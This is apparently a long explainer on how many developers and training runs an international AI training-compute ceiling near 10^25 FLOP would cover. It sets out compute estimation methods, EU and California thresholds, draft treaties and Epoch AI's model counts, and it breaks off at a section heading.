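# How many actors and training runs an international ceiling near 10^25 FLOP would cover

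## What is a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP, and why would anyone set it there?

A compute ceiling is a rule that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of arithmetic. Its advocates want governments to adopt one by treaty, so that developers in one country cannot exceed the limit while those in another comply. The idea depends on how companies currently build AI. To train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a developer runs a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually corrects them until the network predicts the text well. This is done by multiplication and addition on specialised chips, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. Treaty drafters who would rather limit dangerous abilities limit arithmetic instead, because a developer can calculate the amount before training starts,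 while nobody can work out in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

The ceiling is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, whereas chip makers quote a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a single H100 running at that speed would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Developers do it in months by using thousands of chips at once.

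### Counting the arithmetic

For language models a rule of thumb needs only two facts, the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, by Epoch AI (a nonprofit that keeps a large public database of AI models), derives the factor of six from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the network reads a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used the same factor, and the European Commission (2025) now gives the formula to companies that need to determine their status under EU law.

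Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model has 405 billion parameters and that the team trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta publishes the same figure. The run used nearly four times the compute that a 10^25 FLOP ceiling would allow. To stay under the ceiling with the same training text, a developer would have to limit the model to about 107 billion parameters.

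Because the rule multiplies size by data, a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that this took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the rule counts only these active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above a 10^25 ceiling.

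When a company discloses neither the model's size nor the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the fraction of peak speed actually achieved, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large runs. The results are much rougher. The European Commission expects a company to estimate its own training compute to within 30%, but outsiders are far less accurate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence bands extend by a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction, depending on how much it had to guess. For a model that Epoch places at 10^25 with the middle grade of confidence, the band runs from 10^24 to 10^26.

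Whoever sets a ceiling must also decide which compute counts toward it. For the models it regulates most strictly, the European Commission counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discarded. It excludes exploratory experiments and the compute that trained a "teacher" model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs. Leaving out the teacher's compute may be tolerable in a reporting rule, but it would matter more under a ban, because a developer could stay below the ceiling by distilling a model that someone had trained above it before the ban began.

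### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Governments have already written amounts of training compute into law as reporting thresholds, which developers may exceed if they take on certain duties. The EU's AI Act, under *Article 51* in the European Commission's published text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It may continue training, but unless it successfully argues that its model does not belong in the category, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

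California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law contains no ban either, but it requires developers of these models to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

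The bans are in draft treaties, which no state has adopted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which even possessing or using a system would be illegal, and regulation of everything between 10^21 and 10^24. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. It would also forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would require a declaration, advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

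The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. Many of those are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could recall them. To prevent large improvements to these models, the draft separately bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. This is far stricter than anything in force. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit.

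| Training compute | Source of the line | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti | Regulation and safeguards |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Declaration, approval, monitoring |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training |
| 10^24 | Miotti; Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (European Commission) | Notification and safety duties |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 (AGORA) | Transparency and incident reports |

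Neither treaty draft sets its ban at 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling there would turn the EU's threshold into a ban like those in the drafts, and the argument for it has to draw on the reasons for both the threshold and the bans.

### Reasons for a line below the frontier

MIRI's researchers give their reasons for such a ceiling in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Their main aim is to prevent superintelligence, by which they mean an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They do not think current models are dangerous in that sense, which raises the question of why they would forbid anyone to train another model of the same size.

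The main reason for a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP is that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI sees two obstacles to estimating this from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. There is no settled way to translate an error rate into real-world abilities, such as doing AI research unaided. The curves also hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are currently changing. MIRI calls its own choice of 10^24 a gamble that this much compute, with the methods available when the agreement starts, will not be enough to build a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

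Improving algorithms are another reason to set the ceiling low. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent rate is faster. It envisions the agreement taking effect one to two years after the draft. At the threefold rate, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 achieved at the time of writing. A 10^24 ceiling delayed by two years would therefore permit about the same ability as an immediate 10^25 ceiling, and a 10^25 ceiling with the same delay would permit correspondingly more. The draft includes restrictions on AI research meant to slow this progress, which a ceiling alone would lack.

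MIRI admits that a lower ceiling is harder to enforce. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, and the smaller run costs only about a million dollars. A lower ceiling therefore means more places where somebody could break it. MIRI decided not to give this much weight. That choice is defensible if the alternative is extinction, but less so if the ceiling serves a smaller purpose.

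Keeping new models from helping people make biological or chemical weapons is a smaller purpose in this sense. The concern is weapons uplift, the added ability that a person gains from the model, especially uplift to novices. Miotti's draft quotes 2023 testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI systems that enable biological weapons were likely within two to three years. According to MIRI, AI companies had begun to say by late 2025 that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help.

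If the best models of 2025 were already close to the danger, a ceiling at the size of the largest training runs would be too high to prevent it. Scher and colleagues list two open-weight models that were near the frontier in ability: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. If models of this class can give a novice serious help, a ceiling meant to stop new ones must be near 10^25 FLOP or lower.

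This is a premise of such proposals that nobody has established, and it is weak in several places. A company that "cannot rule out" uplift has only failed to show that there is none. The companies were also describing frontier models, and a cheaper model that comes close to them on general tests may not come close on the skills that matter for making a pathogen or a nerve agent. A ban on new training would also not affect models people have already downloaded, so any dangerous help that DeepSeek-R1 gives would remain available.

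The weapons argument does not quite support a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, either. Both of the models that motivate it fall below that level, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of two and a half and gpt-oss-120b by a factor of two, so the ceiling would have allowed them. Anyone who accepts the argument should want a line below 4 × 10^24, which is most of the way from 10^25 to MIRI's figure. The case for 10^25 must then rest on another reason, perhaps that the number is already in European law, or that a lower one would cover too many people.

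California's SB 53 addresses the same danger but starts at 10^26 FLOP. Its definition of catastrophic risk begins with expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Legislators said they chose the higher threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote in the law's opening findings that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation might then be needed. Defenders of a low ceiling think such models already pose that risk.

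The largest training run on public record is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the proposed ceiling. Some estimates for newer models are higher, but their developers have not confirmed them. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the hardware method to estimate roughly 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, based on 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model it describes as "probably Mythos 5", which would be 130 times the ceiling.

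OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. A ceiling at 10^25 would prohibit anyone from repeating that training run. A frontier-only cap, meaning a ceiling close to the largest existing runs, would allow it and restrict only the leading developers. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, is a convenient proxy for such a cap.

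### Whom a ceiling covers

Critics of a low ceiling can say that it would cover dozens of firms, universities and states. Whether they are right depends on what "cover" means, and it could mean at least three things.

The actors covered by a ceiling may be the developers who have already trained a model above it and would have to stop making new ones of that size. Their number depends on where the treaty sets the ceiling. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 were above 10^24. In both cases there are fewer developers than models, since one company often trains several.

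It may instead refer to operators, meaning anyone who runs enough chips to cross the line, whether or not they want to. A cloud company that rents out its machines can be in this position without ever training a large model. Nobody would order it to stop anything, but inspectors would have to check what its chips were doing to verify compliance with the ban. The MIRI draft applies monitoring very broadly, requiring it for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab.

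Or it may refer to developers who train below the ceiling and must declare their training runs. Their number depends on the reporting threshold, which negotiators would set separately from the ceiling. In the MIRI draft that threshold is 10^22 FLOP, which even a small model can exceed. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 600 million parameters, less than a six-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Its training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, thirteen times the MIRI threshold.

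A university lab could thus have to admit inspectors to its machine room and file declarations, even though it lacks the means to break the treaty's ban. Raising the ban from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would let the developers of models like DeepSeek-R1 train more of them, but the lab would face the same requirements unless the negotiators also raised the other two thresholds.

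## How many models have been trained above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP?

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained about two publicly known models above 10^26 FLOP and about 33 at or above 10^25. For 10^24, the best estimate is between 50 and 100, though the number may be somewhat higher. Outsiders compiled all of these counts from company announcements, test scores and guesses about hardware. The counts are less complete at lower thresholds because the people who keep them pay most attention to the largest models.

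### The list at 10^25

The 33 models come from a list kept by Epoch AI, which gives a figure for 25 of them. Here they are in order of compute:

| Model | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Precision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 | High | Developer's own figure |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 | Low | Developer's comparison with GPT-4 |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 | Low | Size and data |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 | Low | Cost |
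| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 | High | Size and data |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 | High | Size and data |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | Low | Benchmarks |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | Low | Benchmarks |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 | High | Size and data |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Low | Hardware and time |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | Low | Hardware and benchmarks |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | Low | Benchmarks |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 | High | Size and data |
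| Grok-2 | 3.0 | High | Hardware and time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | Low | Cost |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | Low | Benchmarks |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | Low | Benchmarks |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | Low | Benchmarks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | High | Size and data |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | Low | Hardware and benchmarks |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 | High | Size and data (still in training) |
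| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | Low | Benchmarks |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 | 46 | High | Hardware and time |
| GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | No figure | Speculative | Ability and developer's hardware |

Epoch also has 22 models that it thinks fall below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

To find candidates, Epoch's researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked more briefly at the other developers in the database. They also checked the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For lesser-known developers, they relied on benchmarks, standard tests such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A language model became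 a candidate if it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all known to have reached 10^25 FLOP. On two Chinese leaderboards, the researchers set a lower threshold, based on the scores of models known to fall just short of 10^25 FLOP.

This search would miss a large model that nobody had entered on a leaderboard or offered for download. It could also miss a model whose developer used compute inefficiently, since a training run can exceed 10^25 FLOP, and so fall under a ban, but still produce a model that scores below GPT-4.

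Video models have no standard tests, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25. Epoch listed OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 because viewers preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had the chips for a larger run. Kling and Seedance, two other strong video models, are among the 22 unresolved cases. Epoch found no image generators or audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

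### How good are the estimates?

Epoch's estimates are firmest where developers published a model's size and the amount of training data, which Epoch multiplied together as in the Llama example. It used this method for seven of the 25. For Grok-2 and Grok-3, Epoch based its estimates on xAI's hardware, the length of training, and statements by the company and Elon Musk. Estimates based on cost are less precise. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch converts to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

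Another seven figures rest mainly on benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch took models whose training compute it knew and fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. When a developer hadn't disclosed a model's compute, Epoch used the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores, and took the median across benchmarks. Because algorithms keep improving, including older, less efficient models in the fit would have made the estimates for every newer model too high. Epoch therefore used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

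Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only benchmark scores, but two of the errors put models above 10^25 FLOP that were trained with less. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 and was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Neither is on the list, because Epoch uses published details where it has them, but it can't correct its estimates this way for companies that publish nothing. Five of the seven estimates Epoch reports from this test were too high. The sample is small, but if the tendency is real, it inflates the count at 10^25.

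If the seven benchmark-based figures were all too high by the average factor, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, GPT-4 Turbo would be at about 10^25, and the other four would stay above 10^25. This source of error could therefore remove two or three of the 33 models on the list.

The eight entries without a figure are harder to assess. Epoch did not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation while answering and may therefore score better than their training compute would predict. It reasons that OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and had enough chips for a run of this size. It makes a similar argument for GPT-4.1, which outperformed GPT-4.5 and was trained when OpenAI had more hardware. These are sensible guesses, but they are the part of the total most open to dispute.

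Epoch labels nine of its figures high-precision, 14 low-precision and two speculative. These labels resemble the confidence grades in its wider database but do not match them exactly. For instance, the list labels GPT-4 low-precision, while Epoch's documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate because the figure depends on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware. The count ranges from nine models, using only the high-precision entries, to 55, including all 22 unresolved cases.

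### Small changes to the line

Even if every estimate were exact, a ceiling "near 10^25 FLOP" could cover anything from a dozen to two dozen of the 25 models with a compute figure, depending on where negotiators put the line. Twelve of the 25 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25, and doubling the line from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 would remove nine. A line at 3 × 10^25 would leave 12 models, one at 5 × 10^25 would leave six, and one at 10^26 would leave two.

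The count also depends slightly on whether the threshold includes models at exactly 10^25 FLOP. Epoch includes them, whereas the EU's presumption starts above that amount. Inflection-2 is at 10^25 FLOP, according to its developer. Inflection-2.5 may be below it. The company said that the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch rounded this up to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2.

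The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. The list of 33 has separate entries for o1 and GPT-4o, but they share one large training run if OpenAI made o1 by further training GPT-4o. Epoch AI's forecasting paper, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), instead counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Applying that rule strictly might shorten the list by a few entries.

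### Above 10^26

The mid-2025 list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and only Grok-3 is clearly over that threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and its estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the threshold even if the true figure were a quarter as large. Epoch inferred its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 by comparing it with Anthropic's smaller models and with rival models of the same generation. Epoch's range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold.

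Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also reported two public models above 10^26 FLOP, citing Epoch's data as of April 2025. Anthropic had not yet released Claude Opus 4, so the second model must have been a different one. Epoch has apparently since revised its estimate for that model downwards, and with so few models above the threshold, a single revision can halve the count.

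Grok 4 has since brought the number of models with a published Epoch estimate above 10^26 FLOP to three, and Anthropic's Mythos would add at least one more if the unconfirmed figures for it are right. Models above this threshold are still the easiest to count, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model seldom hides it. The count's weakness is that companies training at this scale disclose the least about how they do it.

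### Above 10^24

No list comparable to the one at 10^25 FLOP exists for 10^24 FLOP. The historical figures come from Kumar and Manning's count of "notable" models in Epoch's database. A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or undisputed historical importance. Three notable models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021, eight by the end of 2022 and 19 by the end of 2023. Kumar and Manning did not use the 2024 data to fit their forecasts, because new models take some months to reach the database.

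For mid-2025 the best figure is the range of 50 to 100 given by Scher and colleagues. Epoch's counts on either side of the line allow a rough check. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23, and its list has 33 at 10^25. If the number of models falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, the number above 10^24 is the geometric mean of the two:

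√(324 × 33) ≈ 103

At the end of 2023, 54 notable models were above 10^23 FLOP and four were above 10^25. The same calculation applied to those counts gives about 15 models above 10^24, but the true count was 19. Because the method gave a somewhat low estimate in the only case where it can be tested, the upper end of Scher and colleagues' range looks more likely than the lower, and a total a little over 100 would not be surprising.

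| Line (FLOP) | End of 2021, notable | End of 2022, notable | End of 2023, notable | Mid-2025, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 9 | 29 | 54 | At least 324 |
| 10^24 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 50 to 100 |
| 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The jump between the last two columns is partly real growth and partly a change in which models are counted. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A count limited to notable models with specific estimates would have included about a quarter of the total.

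Much of this gap follows from the notability criteria. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so it qualifies on cost alone. A model at 10^24 costs only about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, right at the cost threshold, and the cost falls as chips improve. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) calculated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that training at 10^23 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in late 2023. Models below the cost threshold have to qualify in another way, such as through citations or users. These take time to accumulate, and many competent models never get enough of either.

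Counts of notable models also become less complete further below the frontier. Epoch warns that two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run, there may be at least four times as many models as the notable ones with known compute. At the end of 2023, the largest model, Gemini Ultra, had used 50 times 10^24 FLOP, so the count of 19 was probably fairly complete. By mid-2025, Grok-3 had used 460 times 10^24 FLOP. A count of notable models above 10^24 would now leave out a large share of the developers affected by a ban at that level, mostly smaller ones.

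Many downloadable models were trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Besides DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, they include Qwen2 at 3.0 × 10^24 and Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon-180B was the largest downloadable model that Rahman and colleagues knew of in April 2024. Qwen2.5 72B and the largest of the original Llama 3 models came closer to 10^25. A ceiling at 10^24 would have forbidden all of these training runs, which a ceiling at 10^25 would have allowed.

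### Runs and models that no list includes

A ban on training applies to every run above the ceiling, but Epoch can count only announced models. Developers abandon some runs and keep other models for internal use. Rahman and colleagues noted that a company may also keep a large model secret, and they did not know how many had done so. Epoch counts Llama 4 Behemoth because Meta announced it during training, but it would not have counted an identical run at a company that waited until the model was finished to announce it. Even models that are released are announced weeks or months after training, so any list is slightly out of date when it appears.

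Some companies don't disclose which AI model their products run on. Rahman and colleagues found this in cybersecurity and business software, where a chatbot might run on the vendor's own large model or on one rented from OpenAI. They could not tell which Salesforce's EinsteinGPT used. These products probably affect a count at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP more than one at 10^25, where the expense of training is harder to conceal.

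Other well-known models lack a confirmed compute figure. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have exceeded it. By that October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 confirmed and 94 unconfirmed models, so more than two-fifths of the combined total lacked the details needed for an estimate.

Modified versions are the largest omission by number, though not by compute. Epoch does not count the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B separately, and its database records fine-tuning compute in a different column from the main total. A model listed slightly under 10^25 FLOP could therefore cross a ceiling that included post-training. Most modifications use far less compute than that. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a project to adapt existing frontier models for "sovereign AI", used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger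 model and 1.6 × 10^23 for its smaller one. Both amounts are well below a 10^25 ceiling but exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 on post-training.

The same developers also adjusted the values of an existing model using 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 49 hours on a single modern chip. Nobody could keep a complete count of modifications this small. They would also fall below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 80 times the compute used here.

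### Totals for 2026

Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. Epoch's database grew from over 3,000 models of all sizes in September 2025 to over 3,700 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But in late November 2026, its page on models above 10^25 FLOP still showed the list of 33 from mid-2025.

The annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) draws on the same database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Its section on compute plots models by training compute but does not total those above any threshold. The yearly totals can't replace such a count, because they fell over a period in which the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from four to more than 30. The counts also differ between versions of the report. The PDF has 50 American and 30 Chinese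 notable models for 2025, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, has 59 and 35. Epoch's continual additions to the database may explain the difference.

Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, Epoch must estimate training compute indirectly for the models most likely to be above 10^25 FLOP, so a new list would probably have a larger share of speculative entries than the old one.

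Some trade websites counted 12 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. That is hard to believe because Epoch had already named 33 the year before, 25 of them with figures, and a count of models ever trained can fall only if someone revises the estimates. By contrast, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that month in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

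The pace of earlier releases gives a rough idea of the current total. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month trained above 10^25 FLOP. If that rate had merely continued after mid-2025, the total would reach nearly 70 by the end of 2026, close to Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 for that date.

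## Which companies, universities and states trained them?

Twelve companies, ten of them American or Chinese, trained the 33 models that had reached 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. No university or government laboratory had trained a model that large. Two Swiss universities, two institutions in Abu Dhabi and an American nonprofit have trained models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

### The companies at 10^25

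The table below sorts Epoch AI's list by developer. The last column shows each company's largest model among those with a compute figure, so a company drops out of the count if the ceiling is set above that model's compute.

| Company | Country | Models at or above 10^25 | Largest figure (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | 2 | 46 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 15 |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 |
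| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. American companies trained 26, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and Aramco one.

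A higher ceiling would cover fewer companies, and the number falls quickly. A ceiling just above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer cover Inflection, Huawei or Aramco, the only Saudi entry in the table. One just above 2.2 × 10^25 would also leave out Nvidia and Mistral, so seven companies in two countries would remain. Above 3.6 × 10^25 there are five companies, all American. At 10^26 only xAI and Anthropic remain, and Anthropic's inclusion depends on a speculative compute figure for Claude Opus 4.

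The eight models without a compute figure all come from OpenAI and Google. Both companies have other models well above 10^25, so the missing figures don't change the number of companies covered at the lower thresholds. One or more of the eight might exceed 10^26, in which case a frontier-only cap at that level would have covered three or four companies in mid-2025 instead of two, still all in one country. xAI's later Grok 4 also exceeded 10^26, but xAI was already counted.

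Uncertainty in the estimates affects the number of companies less than the number of models. If Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro turned out to be below 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic and Google would still be on the list because of several other models. Keeping only the nine high-precision estimates would cut the list to seven companies in the United States and China, but it would exclude OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose estimates are imprecise because they disclose so little. Nobody seriously doubts that those three have passed 10^25. The doubtful entries are companies whose largest models barely reach the threshold, and Aramco is the least certain because it has only one low-precision estimate, 10% above the threshold.

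Errors in the other direction could add companies, because Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models are above the line. The total must be below 34, the number if all 22 were above the line and each came from a different new developer, since one of them is the video model Seedance from ByteDance, which is already counted. Large developers also tend to release several models each, so the 22 could plausibly add a few companies but not two dozen.

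Some of the companies have since changed. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so what remains of that company would lose little from a ban. Epoch AI's more recent data list xAI as SpaceXAI.

Countries are harder to count than companies because researchers assign models to countries in different ways. The table uses each company's headquarters. Rahman and colleagues classed Google DeepMind's models as multinational from April 2023, when Google merged its London-based DeepMind with its own AI team. Their rule would add the United Kingdom to the four countries at 10^25. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where any of its authors has an institutional affiliation, which can add countries that neither paid for the training nor hosted it. For a treaty, the relevant country is the one whose government can give orders to the developer or the owner of the computers, and headquarters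 indicate that better than authors' affiliations do.

Whether any state has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP depends on how much control makes a company part of the state. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines "government" broadly, including ministries, state-backed research bodies, and partnerships with private firms in which the government has enough leverage to put national objectives first. Aramco easily fits that definition because the Saudi state owns most of its shares. Someone who thinks the Chinese government has similar leverage over Huawei, Zhipu and ByteDance would also count China, bringing the total to two states, both acting through companies already in the table.

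### Companies that have come close or crossed since

Several Chinese developers were not far below 10^25 in 2025. Lu and colleagues list the active parameters and training tokens of four large mixture-of-experts models, and the usual rule gives their training compute:

| Company | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (largest open version) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 |
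| StepFun | Step-3 | 38 billion | Over 20 trillion | At least 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |

All four would break a ban at 10^24 FLOP but comply with one at 10^25. Moonshot would have needed about 3.4 times as much compute to reach 10^25, and Alibaba about twice as much. Alibaba's earlier model, Qwen2.5 72B, came closer, at 7.9 × 10^24. Yi Lightning, from another Chinese company, 01.AI, also fell just short of 10^25, according to Epoch AI.

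Alibaba is the most likely new member of the group at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, passes that threshold at about 46 billion active parameters, roughly double the number in the table. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max may well have passed it. Stanford HAI labels that model on its chart of American and Chinese training compute but gives no figure, and Alibaba has not disclosed the model's active parameter count.

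More Chinese companies may have passed 10^25 FLOP since. *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, a news article in The Decoder about a Stanford analysis, reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations were openly publishing high-performance models. Besides DeepSeek, it names Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. The article gives no compute figures, and a model can perform well with far less than 10^25 FLOP, as DeepSeek's did. If all of these organisations eventually passed that threshold, the number of companies above it would approach two dozen. The number of countries would stay at four, because China is already included.

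### Universities and state-backed laboratories at 10^24

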